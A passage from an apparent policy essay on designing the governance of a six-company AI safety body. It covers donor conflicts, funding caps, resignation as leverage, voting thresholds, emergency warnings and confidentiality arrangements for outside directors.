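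In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" in response. That is a significant concession, but a tie to a donor does not show that the donor influenced any finding. The allegation also rests on one outlet's reporting, so it is better evidence that such ties need disclosure than that the panel's work is unsound.

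The six-company body should count a foundation that holds shares in a member company as a company donor. It could ask every donor to declare such holdings, and could cap each foundation's gift at 10% of the budget ($300,000). Replacing a departing company would then take at least two foundations, which means more work for the fundraisers, but no single foundation would supply as much of the budget as the company had.

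### Resignation as a sanction

Advisers without a vote can still resign, and Schuett and colleagues list resignation, or the threat of it, among the ways to put pressure on a company that has no legal duty to listen. Resignations had mixed results in the seven cases. Axon paused its drone project after nine advisers resigned together, but the Partnership on AI and GNI changed little after members left.

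What each group objected to probably explains much of the difference. Axon's advisers objected to one plan, which the company could drop the same week. Access Now and the NYU centre objected to how a whole organisation worked, which no board could have fixed in a few days even if it had agreed. A body with many members can also lose one without much embarrassment.

A charter can make resignation more effective by giving departing advisers the right to publish their reasons, leaving out only technical secrets. It should not contain a clause like GIFCT's on damage to the organisation's reputation.

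The eight-vote rule also gives a joint resignation some force. If all five outside directors resign, the six companies cannot reach eight votes, so they cannot change the charter or pass a new budget until outside groups have filled the seats. The outside directors could abuse this power by resigning over something trivial. To limit the damage, the previous year's budget should continue automatically, and the board should still make ordinary decisions by simple majority.

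### Whether outsiders slow urgent work or leak secrets

Companies have some reason to fear delay. The secretariat of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative has long experience of groups in which governments, oil and mining companies and civil society share control. It reported that many of these groups had almost "dragged themselves into a halt" over their internal rules before they published anything. AI also changes faster than mining. Wei and colleagues favour wider participation but accept that it can slow policy down.

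But the secretariat argued for starting the work while the rules were still under discussion. An AI body could do the same, with its staff designing tests and passing on warnings during the 12 weeks of consultation. Companies can also be slow on their own, as the Frontier Model Forum was with its information-sharing agreement.

Emergencies need a separate rule. If a company discovers that its model can help someone attack a power grid, staff should be able to warn the other members within hours and without a vote. The outside directors could review the decision two weeks later. They could not stop a bad warning before it went out, but delaying a good one would usually do more harm.

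Secrecy is the harder problem, because a leaked jailbreak could help an attacker immediately. But most decisions that need eight votes do not involve such details. For those that do, two of the five outsiders could sign the same confidentiality agreements as company staff, read everything, and check the summary given to the other three. The companies already share these secrets with direct competitors, so two more readers under the same rules would add little risk.

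The outsiders might still one day block a useful decision for a bad reason, such as refusing to admit a company they dislike when its models most need watching. A company might also refuse to join a body that could overrule it, and Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers for that reason. If an outside veto meant that only three of the six companies joined, a body with a purely advisory board and all six could well do more for safety in its first years. The founders could then start with the advisory board and set a date in the charter for the outsiders to receive their votes.
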